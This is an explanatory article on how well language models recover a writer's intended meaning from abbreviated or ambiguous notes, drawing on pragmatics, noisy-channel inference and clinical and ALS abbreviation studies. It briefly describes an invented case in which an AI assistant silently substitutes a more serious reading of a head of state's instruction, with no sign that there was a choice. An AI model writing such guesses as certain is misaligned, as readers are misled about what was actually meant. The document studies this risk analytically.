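# Can a language model recover what a colleague meant from poorly written notes?

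## What it means to recover someone's meaning from bad notes

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from huge amounts of writing and uses them to produce new text. People commonly use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn a colleague's rough notes into clear paragraphs. The paragraphs are usually grammatical and easy to read, but they may not match what the colleague meant. The person who pasted in the notes often can't tell, because they needed help understanding them.

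The *intended meaning* of a note is what its writer wanted a reader to understand, whether or not the words convey it. *Silent substitution* occurs when a rewrite replaces that meaning with another and nothing in the text shows the change. A smooth rewrite also removes the visible garbling that would have made a reader careful.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry. The head of state doesn't specify whether the ministry should act or only prepare to act, because the difference seems too obvious to mention. The assistant assumes the more serious reading, and nothing in its letter shows that there was a choice. At the ministry, a second AI system treats the letter as an order, and the minister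 takes the lack of hedging in that system's summary as a sign of urgency.

Office notes can go wrong in the same way, though the stakes are usually lower. In conversation, people often catch such misunderstandings. Abbaschian cites research in which speakers stopped to fix one about once every 1.4 minutes. The reader of a note has to find the writer before they can clear up a misunderstanding together.

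### An example note

Suppose a colleague leaves this after a phone call:

> Spoke w Dana re Q3. nums prob ok not final. hold off on client til legal back? can do fri

Most people who work in an office could make something of it. It has three defects, though, and each needs a different repair.

Errors of form are departures from standard spelling, punctuation or grammar, such as "w", "nums", "prob", "til", "fri" and the missing capitals. They are the most visible defect but the least harmful, because each abbreviation here has only one likely expansion. A reader takes "nums" as "numbers" and "prob" as "probably" almost without noticing.

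Missing words are more serious. "Can do fri" omits both who is available, which could be the writer, Dana or the reader, and what they can do on Friday. "Hold off on client" omits the action to delay, which could be calling the client, sending them the figures or billing them. "Prob ok" omits whose opinion it is. It could be Dana's view of the numbers or the writer's impression from the call. Anyone who turns "can do fri" into a full sentence has to put somebody before "can", because an English sentence normally needs a subject, and "I can do Friday" is the easiest repair whether or not it is right.

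Wording can also be ambiguous, even after someone has fixed the spelling and filled the gaps. "Until legal is back" could mean until the legal department replies or until the company's lawyer returns from leave. The question mark may indicate a proposal for the reader to approve, a question Dana raised, or the writer's own doubt. "Not final" could mean that the figures may still change or that nobody has signed them off.

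These defects overlap. The note "legal back" could be described as missing a few words, such as "to us" or "from leave". A rough test is to correct the spelling, add the obvious words, and ask whether two sensible people would still act differently on the result. With this note, one would watch the inbox for an email from the legal department, and the other would look up when the lawyer's holiday ends.

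### What the writer meant and what the words mean

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave the classic account of the gap between what a person means and what their words mean. He first set aside a use of "mean" that involves no message. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell, by contrast, can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken. Both uses apply to a rushed note. Its dropped vowels mean, in the way that spots do, that the writer was in a hurry, though the writer wasn't trying to tell anyone that.

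Grice offered a rough definition of the kind of meaning that carries a message. A person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with a driver who flashes their headlights at an oncoming car at night. The other driver works out that the flash is an attempt to tell them their lights are off, and for that reason believes that they are off.

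On this account, what someone means on a particular occasion depends on what they intend, and it can differ from the standard meaning of their words. But Grice thought that a person who means something must assume the audience has at least some chance of recognising the intention. So the colleague can't write "hold off on client" and mean "call the client now" without some private arrangement with the reader.

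Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, distinguishes three things in Grice's work: what a sentence means, what a person said by uttering it on a given occasion, and what the person meant by uttering it. Suppose a colleague writes "hold off on client til legal back?" The words themselves are about delaying something that concerns some client. The colleague used them to talk about one particular client. The colleague may have meant "please don't send them the figures yet", or perhaps "am I right that we should wait?"

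People leave part of what they mean unwritten because they expect the reader to work it out. Grice called this *conversational implicature*. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from him, one person mentions being low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that it is open. The speaker can cancel the inference, without contradicting themselves, by adding that they don't know whether it is open.

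A colleague who writes "not final" about some numbers probably means that nobody should pass them on yet, although the note doesn't say so. This makes the note hard to rewrite. "The numbers are not final" leaves the inference to a reader who may know less than the original reader did. "Please do not share the numbers" turns a hint into an order that the colleague may not have wanted to give.

*Faithfulness to the source* is agreement between a rewrite and the words of the notes. A faithful rewrite doesn't invent deadlines or promises, but it can still get the intended meaning wrong. Suppose the colleague and Dana discussed the second quarter and the colleague typed "Q3" by mistake. The rewrite "I spoke with Dana about the third quarter" matches the note but is false, and nobody could discover the error by comparing the two texts. The rewrite "Should we hold off on the client until Legal is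 back?" is also faithful, but it fails if the colleague was thinking of the lawyer's holiday and the reader thinks of the legal department.

Conversely, a rewrite can add things that aren't in the note and still be right. "Please don't send the client the figures before our lawyer returns from leave" adds a verb, an object and a reason for the lawyer's absence. A strict checker would mark all three as additions, but they may be exactly what the colleague had in mind.

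Some of these differences don't matter. Abbaschian counts a difference in meaning as a misunderstanding only when it is important enough, which depends on how it affects what people do. If the department replies on the morning the lawyer gets back, both readings of "legal back" lead to the same action on the same day. If the reply comes on Tuesday and the lawyer is away for another fortnight, a wrong reading makes the client either wait two weeks unnecessarily or hear something too early.

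### Guessing the meaning and asking for it

Language teachers face this problem when they correct a learner's faulty sentence, because they must first decide what the learner was trying to say. In the early 1970s the applied linguist S. P. Corder distinguished two ways of deciding. If the learner is available, the teacher can ask, in the learner's first language if necessary, and then put the answer into correct form. Corder called the result an *authoritative reconstruction*. If the learner isn't available, the teacher has to work from the sentence, its context and whatever they know about the learner, which produces a *plausible reconstruction*.

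Corder also pointed out that some errors are covert, where the sentence is well formed but doesn't mean what the learner intended. A teacher who reads the sentence on its own sees nothing to correct. Typing "Q3" for "Q2" in a note is this kind of error.

A model working from the notes alone produces a plausible reconstruction of what the colleague meant. A better model, or one that has seen more of the background, will produce a more plausible one, but no reconstruction is authoritative until the colleague supplies or confirms the meaning.

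Grice's paper ends with a short discussion of how people settle doubts about meaning, which fits Corder's distinction well. People assume a speaker means what the words normally convey unless they have good reason to think otherwise. When two readings are possible, they look at the context and the speaker's obvious purpose. For example, someone who shouts for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes people also ask the speaker afterwards.

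Asking the colleague may not recover what they originally meant. In a few very difficult cases, Grice wrote, the answer is more like a decision about how others should take the words, and doesn't come from memory. His example was a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in an old book of his, but a colleague looking at a two-week-old note could easily be in the same position. This may not matter much for "can do fri", because the colleague is entitled to decide now what they are offering. It could matter a good deal for "nums prob ok". If that note reported Dana's opinion, a fresh decision by the colleague is poor evidence of what Dana thought.

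### Weighing the readings

Some guesses are better than others, and psycholinguists have a way of comparing them. *Noisy-channel inference* means working out a message by weighing how likely each meaning is against how likely it is to have produced the faulty text. The idea grew out of Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which describes how much a receiver can learn about a signal after noise has damaged it. Roger Levy applied it to sentence comprehension in 2008. Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi tested it on readers in 2013. As a formula:

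P(meaning | text) ∝ P(meaning) × P(text | meaning)

The left side is the probability of a meaning after the reader has seen the text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(meaning) is the *prior*, the probability the reader gave that meaning before seeing the text. P(text | meaning) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a writer with that meaning in mind would have written exactly these words.

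Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi gave people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked what had happened. Readers often answered as if the daughter had received the candle. The literal meaning, that the candle received the daughter, is very unlikely, and a writer could easily have dropped the word "to". Readers kept to the literal meaning more often when the sensible reading required the writer to have added a word by mistake. They departed from it more readily when the surrounding sentences were full of errors. Rough notes have dropped words and many visible errors, so a reader has good reason to go beyond the literal text.

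The phrase "til legal back?" shows how the arithmetic works. All the numbers here are invented. Reading A is that the legal department replies, and reading B is that the lawyer returns from leave. Legal departments owe people replies all the time, so A starts with a prior of 0.9 and B with 0.1. The likelihoods lean the other way. A colleague waiting for a reply could have written "til legal replies" or "til legal ok", and would write "legal back" perhaps 20% of the time. For someone returning from leave, "back" is the obvious word, so the likelihood is 0.4. (The two likelihoods needn't add up to 1, because each belongs to a different supposition about what the colleague meant.)

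| What the reader knows | Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | A: department replies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| | B: lawyer returns | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| The lawyer is away | A: department replies | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| | B: lawyer returns | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

To get each probability, divide the product by the sum of the two products for that reader. For the reader who knows nothing special, reading A gets 0.18 divided by 0.22, or 0.82. For a reader who knows that the lawyer is on leave, the priors might be 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and reading B then gets 0.82. The words and the likelihoods are the same in both cases, so knowing about the leave is enough to reverse the answer. With these likelihoods, the reader should pick B, the lawyer's return, whenever its prior is above one in three.

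A model that has seen only the note is like a reader with no special knowledge. It relies on what it learned from other people's writing, and no amount of that would reveal when this lawyer is on holiday. Experiments would have to measure how accurately models read shorthand when they do have the necessary context.

Shannon's theory also provides a way to measure how much doubt remains. The *entropy* of a set of possibilities is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, so an even choice between two readings has an entropy of exactly one bit. The reader with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 had 0.47 bits of uncertainty before seeing the phrase and 0.68 bits afterwards, when the probabilities were 0.82 and 0.18. The reader became less sure because the colleague's wording fits the unexpected reading better than the expected one. A rewrite that gives only the more probable reading omits this useful information about the note.

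If a note contains four choices like this one and a model picks the more probable reading each time, the chance that all four are right is about 0.45, assuming the choices are independent. The model's paragraph would more likely than not contain a mistake, even though each guess was sensible.

A further weakness comes from the prior, which biases noisy-channel inference towards ordinary readings of strange messages. Those readings are usually right, because most strange messages are ordinary ones with a mistake in them. But people also write notes when something unusual has happened, and the ordinary reading is most likely to be wrong then.

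Abbaschian raises a different limit. Shannon assumed that sender and receiver share a fixed code, so the receiver only has to recover the signal, but people have no such shared code. Two readers can receive "til legal back?" letter for letter and interpret it differently, because each relies on private habits and background knowledge. The calculation above deals with this by treating the writer's choice of words as the source of the noise, and it works only as well as the reader's estimate of how this colleague writes.

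### How well people judge whether others understand them

Writers generally can't tell when their notes are unclear. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on e-mail, which lacks the gestures and intonation that carry tone in speech. People tended to overestimate how well they communicated over e-mail. The last two experiments suggested that the reason was egocentrism, the difficulty of getting outside one's own point of view. Someone typing a sarcastic remark "hears" the sarcasm, so it seems obvious to them.

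Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had found the same thing in speech. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, forty pairs of participants, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences. In one, Angela kills "the man with the gun", and either of them could have the gun. The speaker tried to convey an assigned meaning, the listener guessed which meaning it was, and the speaker estimated whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood them 61% of the time.

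Speakers mostly erred by thinking they had been understood when they hadn't. When a listener had misunderstood, the speaker believed the message had got through in 46% of cases. When the listener had understood, the speaker doubted it in only 12%. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, instead gives 46% as the share of supposed successes that were failures. Only the first reading fits the totals, since 88% of the 61% understood plus 46% of the 39% misunderstood comes to about 72%, the share speakers believed had been understood.

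Keysar and Henly then told 37 other people what each speaker had meant and played them the recordings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, a little under the true figure, so knowing the intended meaning wasn't enough to cause the overestimate. Keysar attributed the overestimate to the act of speaking, which takes mental effort and makes speakers very aware of their own pauses and stresses. If the same is true of writing, which this experiment didn't test, a note's writer is a worse judge of its clarity than someone else who knows what the writer meant.

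The researchers picked these sentences because they were ambiguous, so the 39% figure doesn't estimate how often listeners misunderstand ordinary talk. The more interesting finding is the gap between how often speakers thought they were understood and how often they were. Keysar suspected that this gap is wider in daily life, since these speakers knew in advance that every sentence had two meanings.

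Readers are no better at spotting the problem. Schonwlad reports that the listeners were just as confident when wrong as when right. In a later experiment, described in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and the other chose among four possible meanings. Listeners chose correctly 44% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%. In 61% of the exchanges both people believed they had succeeded, and in about half of those both were wrong.

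The researchers also played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners chose correctly 35% of the time but believed they had done so 65% of the time.

Lau and colleagues argue that their results apply directly to one-way messages, including e-mails and notes, because their listeners couldn't ask questions. That seems right about the missing feedback, but their listeners had help that a reader of notes lacks. They could hear a voice, and they chose from a printed list of meanings. Someone reading "til legal back?" without such a list may never notice that it has a second possible meaning.

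For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed junior paediatric doctors at a hospital about conversations in which they handed over 72 patients to one another. In 60% of cases, the most important piece of information didn't get across, although the doctor handing over the patient believed it had. Both sides rated the hand-offs highly. To-do items got across 65% of the time, compared with 38% for items that were simply things to know. If a colleague's notes are at all like hand-offs, a task such as "hold off on client" is more likely to be understood than a fact such as "nums prob ok".

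Working closely together may not help colleagues understand each other's notes, and could make it harder. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. But Kruger and colleagues found no difference between friends and strangers over e-mail, so it is unclear how far this bias extends to written notes between colleagues.

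*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) reports a related effect. Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese, which is far more distant from their own language. Mandarin speakers overestimated more with Northern Jiangsu Chinese than with Spanish. The closer language made listeners more confident, and the extra confidence accounted for the larger overestimate. A polished rewrite is closer to its reader's own language than a note like "nums prob ok", so it may well make readers overestimate their understanding too, though the study didn't test people reading notes.

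## Reading the notes: what models recover and what they cannot

Language models read rough notes well when the shorthand is widely used, or when the input includes what the writer was responding to. On some tests they do better than trained professionals. They do much worse when a note depends on something that only the writer and a few other people know.

### Doctors' shorthand

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors write quickly and abbreviate heavily. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "45 yo m pt undergoing pt for lbp", which describes a 45-year-old male patient having physical therapy for low back pain. The note uses "pt" for both "patient" and "physical therapy".

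To teach a model to read such text, the researchers needed pairs of abbreviated and full sentences. Hospital notes don't come with full versions, and they contain private details about patients. The researchers therefore made the pairs from public web pages about health. Their program replaced phrases that doctors abbreviate with the short forms, so "patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". They then trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to recover the original sentences.

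At first the model left many abbreviations unexpanded. The researchers suspected that it had learned to copy abbreviations unchanged because half of the training snippets also contained ones that the web authors had typed themselves. They worked around this by feeding the model's output back into it until nothing changed, then trying the next most probable version that did change something, provided its score was high enough.

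On four external test sets, the largest version of the model found and correctly expanded between 92.1% and 97.1% of the abbreviations. For one of these sets, clinicians wrote 302 snippets and supplied the full meanings themselves, so the answers were authoritative. For a sample of abbreviations that doctors had typed in real notes, a physician who hadn't written them judged 147 of 154 expansions correct in one set and 150 of 154 in another. Those judgements were probably good, but they could establish only that the expansions were plausible.

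Rajkomar and colleagues also gave 30 of the clinicians' snippets to four groups of three people. Only one group, of laypeople, could use Google.

| Reader | Abbreviations attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 34.9% | 82.8% | 28.6% |
| Laypeople with Google | 82.9% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Medical students | 91.3% | 97.1% | 88.7% |
| Board-certified physicians | 92.4% | 96.0% | 88.7% |
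| T5 model | 98.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

The model's lead over the physicians, 97.6% to 88.7%, comes mostly from abbreviations that the physicians skipped. The researchers had told people to skip any they weren't reasonably confident about, but the physicians also skipped some they use every day, such as "cm". If the physicians had attempted as many abbreviations as the model did, with the same accuracy, they would have scored about 94%, still below the model.

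General-purpose models can now read this kind of shorthand without special training. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, built a test called MedLingo from 100 pieces of jargon in real hospital notes. They kept the context in each question to a minimum because the context in an older test sometimes revealed the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" before asking about an "EC fistula". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 96% right. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, got 83%, and the smallest of the original LLaMA models got 54%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Rajkomar and colleagues, who used different questions. A score of 96% leaves newer models little room to improve on this test.

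The same study helps explain the high scores. Models did better on jargon that appears more often in their training text. Some common hospital shorthand is very rare there. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one collection of hospital notes. But Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents use it with that meaning in Dolma, a training collection of more than two trillion words and word fragments. An abbreviation that two colleagues invented last month wouldn't be in Dolma.

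Other people can also catch mistakes in widely used shorthand. The sample question that Jia and colleagues showed the models expands "creat" as "creatine". A doctor who writes about a high "creat" means creatinine, and any other doctor could correct the error without asking the person who wrote the note.

### Sentences reduced to their initials

Researchers have tested much more extreme shorthand with people who have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Many of them type by looking at letters on a screen, usually at less than ten words a minute. If a model could work out a sentence from the first letter of each word, they would have far less to type. These experiments are also a good test of whether models recover what a writer meant, because the researchers can compare the model's guess with the full sentence.

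Initials alone are often not enough to recover a sentence. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "iipitb", which could stand for "it is pouring in the bay" or "it is pretty in the backyard". The paper tested a Google model with 64 billion parameters that had been trained further on this task. On one set of dialogues, when the model was given the other speaker's previous line, its five best guesses included the exact sentence 74% of the time, roughly double its accuracy without that line.

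The abbreviations in this test were also more careful than a colleague's would be. "Can't" became "ct" and "can" became "c" so that a sentence and its opposite would look different, whereas someone writing in a hurry may well drop the "not".

Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, built the idea into a typing system called SpeakFaster. In simulations on 280 dialogues, the system recovered about two-thirds of the lines from initials and the conversation so far, and about half as many from initials alone. Two people with ALS then typed 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual method.

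These scores count a guess of "yes" for "yeah" as a failure, although the difference would rarely matter in a colleague's notes. But they also allow the model five guesses, and SpeakFaster's users can pick the right one because they know what they want to say. If none is right, they can spell out a word or ask for alternatives to it. Someone reading a colleague's notes may find all five guesses reasonable and have no way to choose between them.

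The people who tested SpeakFaster in the lab also had to leave personal information out of their unscripted conversations. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (Tomanek, Cai and Venugopalan, 2023) shows how much difference such information can make. The five best guesses from its 8-billion-parameter model included the exact sentence 68.3% of the time on general dialogues, but only 22.5% of the time on the everyday messages of one man with ALS. One of his messages, with the names changed, was "great question dude, robin and mommy". Even after the researchers had adapted the model to his earlier messages, it suggested "good q doc, robin and mommy".

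A newer model depends on context too. Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 150 conversations about photographs, with most words cut to their initials. When Gemini knew the speakers' personalities and what was in the photograph, its top five guesses for a conversation's opening line included one with the right meaning 73% of the time, about double its score with the initials alone. The score reached 88% on a second set of sentences, but another language model had written those sentences from the same facts that Gemini later received as context, so the context was bound to be useful. Both scores also depend on the judgment of a small language model, which marked the guesses and accepted any it considered equivalent.

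Even in these experiments, researchers can't be sure that they are measuring what people want to say. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, point out that lab studies often ask people to copy set phrases. This makes errors easy to count, but people normally use these systems to put their own thoughts into words. One of their suggestions is to have users review their own logs and rate how accurate the assisted messages were.

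### Typos, noise and compression

Typos do more damage when there are fewer letters to work with. In the abbreviations that Cai and colleagues tested in 2022, each letter stands for a whole word, so one typo can change the sentence. In ordinary notes, the rest of the word usually shows what the wrong letter should have been. When the researchers simulated typos in 13% of the characters, accuracy fell from 74% to 45%. A version of the model trained on text with typos reached 61%.

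Some models can read text with far more noise than any colleague would produce. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted an invisible character after every character, including spaces, in a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the clean problems and 88.5% of the noisy ones. With three invisible characters after each original one, it still solved 70.6%. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% and then to 2.2%.

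How Qwen3-30B failed is more relevant to rough notes than the scores are. With one invisible character after each visible one and its extended reasoning turned off, the model often wrote out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. The copy was correct in 22.4% of its responses, and the model solved 93% of those problems. In another 44.9%, the copy contained errors or left out important information, and the model solved only 28%. A faulty copy can look like a valid maths problem, so this is a small case of silent substitution. When the researchers showed the model an example of how to clean up a problem beforehand, the share of correct copies rose to 87.5%.

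Models can also read text after another model has compressed it heavily. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to turn long documents into dense strings of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages. By the researchers' measure, text cut to 27.9% of its original length kept 99.5% of its meaning. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed texts than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

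This result may not hold for a colleague's notes. The models that compressed the documents had the full text and were told to keep its meaning recoverable. A hurried colleague leaves out whatever seems obvious at the time, which may be what someone else needs. Even among models, the choice of writer made a large difference. Gemini answered 97.2% of one set of questions correctly from the full documents, 93.5% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 77.1% from Kimi's.

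### Shared codes and private references

In the successful tests, the model could recover the missing information for one of two reasons. Either the writer used a conventional code, such as medical abbreviations, that the model had learned from other people's writing, or the context ruled out most of the possible meanings. The colleague's note about the call with Dana relies on both. "Prob" and "fri" are conventional abbreviations. "Can do fri" is unclear on its own, but would be clear if the model had an earlier message in which someone asked whether the colleague was free on Thursday or Friday.

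Conventional shorthand doesn't help much when it has too many possible meanings. *LELA* (2026) reports results on a test where each acronym has about 200 possible meanings on average. AcroBERT, a model built for this task, chose the right meaning for 72.0% of the acronyms in general text but only 27.4% of those in scientific text. *LELA*'s method, which has a large language model choose among the candidate meanings, beat the best earlier score on scientific text by 19.3 percentage points.

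Private references are harder, because the right meaning may not be among the candidates. Suppose the colleague wrote "do it like Leeds". A model could work out that Leeds is a city and that something happened there, but not that the Leeds client paid in three instalments. Names cause similar trouble. In a 2022 test, Cai and colleagues found that the model sometimes got every word right except a name, which it tended to replace with a more common one. A mistake like that in a rewritten note could put the wrong person in charge of something.

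*Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) found the same limit in real documents. GPT-4 converted 1,618 physicians' notes to a standard format and expanded their abbreviations. A detailed review of 20 notes found no lost content, but the study concludes that language models can't determine what an ambiguous abbreviation means when the context is unclear or incomplete.

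### Which context to supply

The evidence is strongest that earlier messages help. The SpeakFaster results suggest that the most useful one is usually the message the note replies to. The writer's older messages can also help if they resemble the new one. Tomanek and colleagues gave their model four of the man's past messages with each new abbreviation. Accuracy stayed at about 22% when the four were chosen at random, but rose to 30% when they were the most similar ones. Training a small add-on to the model on about 630 of his messages raised accuracy to 38.8%.

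Past messages probably matter most for people who write in an unusual way. When Tomanek and colleagues repeated the training with lines from ten film characters, it helped with only four. The model already did fairly well on the others, whose dialogue resembled the text it had learned from.

A glossary should help with local abbreviations, although the closest evidence comes from training on examples, not from a written list. *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification* (Sung, Hu and Chen, 2024) trained a small language model on notes from hospitals in Minnesota and tested it at a hospital in Taiwan. The model got "PA" wrong every time, even though the correct meaning was among its options. After training on five local examples, it got "PA" right every time. Its accuracy on "DM" rose from 62% to 70% with five examples and to 100% with ten. A large chatbot would probably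 start with a higher score, but it would still lack information about how a particular office uses an abbreviation.

It also helps to say who and what the notes are about, as long as the details relate to that conversation. In the photograph test, Lacosse and colleagues added one kind of context at a time. For opening lines, only adding a list of the people and objects in the picture clearly improved the top five guesses. Tomanek and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from four fixed examples containing the names of people the man often talked to. A list of everyone in the company may not help either if the note is about a call between two of them.

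There is less evidence on whether it helps to explain what the notes are for. For the second set of sentences, Lacosse and colleagues withheld the speaker's purpose, the speaker's emotion and how explicit the sentence was, all together. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, but the effect of withholding purpose alone is unknown. In the photograph conversations, withholding information about the speakers' personalities lowered accuracy by 5 points for opening lines and 9 for replies.

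The most useful additions to the colleague's note would be the message it answers, the team calendar, a line about who Dana is, and a sentence about what the reader plans to do with the result. The message would probably settle what "can do fri" means, and the calendar would show whether the lawyer is away, but neither would show whose opinion "prob ok" is.

### Can text alone convey meaning?

Some researchers argue that a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two people. It receives every message but never sees the world they are talking about. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) summarises the conclusion that the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, because meaning depends on what the speakers intend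 and on the world outside the text. Merrill and colleagues proved a related result in 2021, that in some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text couldn't work out which expressions mean the same thing.

Cheng and Cotterell ask a narrower question that fits rough notes well. They want to know how often any system could identify what a speaker meant from the words alone. They call the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C, which covers everything else that the speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation. The uncertainty that remains after reading the words then has two parts:

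H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the average uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for a reader who has only the words. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that would remain if the reader also had the context, and I(M; C | U) is the part the context would remove.

The phrase "til legal back?" from the first section is an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the lawyer is away one day in seven, and "back" can refer to the lawyer's return only on those days. If the chance of that meaning on those days is 0.7 before anyone reads the phrase, the overall chance is 0.1, as before, and a reader with only the note still has 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A reader who can also check the calendar has 0.15 bits on average, so the calendar removes about half a bit. It raises the chance that the best guess is right from 82% to 96%.

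Cheng and Cotterell turn this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If p is the chance of identifying the meaning and |M| is the number of possible meanings (at least three), then:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The more uncertainty the words leave, the lower the limit. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so a larger model or more training data can't raise the limit.

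One of their experiments involves the same problem as "can do fri", which has no subject. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can work it out, and 20.3% of the 904,996 short subtitle lines in the test did so. A simple rule, which used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, but most lines include the pronoun, so "I" was right for only about a quarter of the missing ones. The theoretical limit was about 93%. Six language models, some of them trained on images as well as text, did little better than the simple rule. They had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models might get closer to the limit. English office notes may also leave out "I" more often than Mandarin television does. Still, the result is a reason not to turn "can do fri" into "I can do Friday" without seeing the rest of the conversation.

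The limit applies to a reader who has only the note. When someone also pastes in the earlier messages and the calendar, the model can read part of the context, so that limit no longer applies. Cheng and Cotterell leave it to later work to determine how much added context helps. The abbreviation experiments partly answer this question, with a single earlier line roughly doubling accuracy.

The calendar entry rules out the same readings of the note whether or not the model understands what a holiday is. A defender of the octopus argument could object that a calendar is only more text, and that the model still has no contact with the lawyer mentioned in it. That may be a good reason to doubt that the model understands the note as a person would, but it isn't a good reason to expect the model to misread it.

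The argument is much stronger when nobody has written the context down. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the speaker and listener share the same context, but the writer and reader of a colleague's notes often don't. If Dana said on the phone that one figure looked wrong and the colleague wrote only "nums prob ok", no old email or calendar will contain the missing fact. A better model would have no more information than a worse one, so someone would have to ask Dana or the colleague.

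## Deciding whether to guess, mark the guess or ask

When a passage in a colleague's notes could mean several things, a model can write one reading as if it were certain, write one and mark it as a guess, or ask which is right. If the model writes a guess as if it were certain and the guess is wrong, it replaces the colleague's meaning with a different one without any sign that it has done so. Asking avoids this, but it interrupts the colleague, who may have left rough notes because they were short of time.

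### When a question is worth asking

A *clarifying question* is one that a model or reader puts to the user or author to settle which of several readings is right. A simple rule is to ask when

p × C > A

where p is the chance that the best guess is wrong, C is the cost of that error and A is the cost of asking. The costs have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of people's time.

In the first section's example, a reader with only the note would take "til legal back?" to mean "until the legal department replies", with a 0.18 chance of being wrong. Suppose asking the colleague takes five minutes. If the wrong reading would create 60 minutes of extra work, the expected loss from guessing is 0.18 × 60, or 10.8 minutes, so the reader should ask. If it would create only 20 minutes of extra work, the expected loss is 3.6 minutes and the reader should guess. Guessing and asking take the same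 expected time when an error creates about 28 minutes of extra work.

Looking something up may take less time than asking. In the previous section's example, checking whether the lawyer was on leave cut the average chance of error to about 4%. If an error would waste 60 minutes, the expected loss is then 2.4 minutes, which no longer justifies interrupting anyone.

Marking the guess often takes less time than asking. Suppose a mark takes the reader one minute on average and leads them to catch half of the errors, perhaps because they know about the lawyer's holiday. These numbers, like the others, are invented to illustrate when marking is useful.

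| Choice | Expected cost if an error costs 20 minutes | Expected cost if an error costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the guess as certain | 3.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Mark the guess | 2.8 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Ask | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

With these figures, marking the guess takes the least time on average when an error would waste between about 11 and 44 minutes. Below that range, the mark isn't worth the time it takes to read, and above it, the model should ask the colleague.

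The most probable reading isn't always the best one to write down. Suppose contacting the client too early wastes 60 minutes and waiting for the lawyer unnecessarily wastes 10. Writing "until the legal department replies" has an expected loss of 10.8 minutes, as before. Writing "until our lawyer returns" is wrong 82% of the time, but its expected loss is only 8.2 minutes. Asking takes five minutes, so it is still better than either guess.

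It also helps to ask about several things at once. If a note contains four choices like this one and each error would waste 20 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 3.6 minutes per choice, which is too little to justify a five-minute question. The expected loss for all four is 14.4 minutes, and one message about them would probably take less time than that because the colleague only has to think back to the call once.

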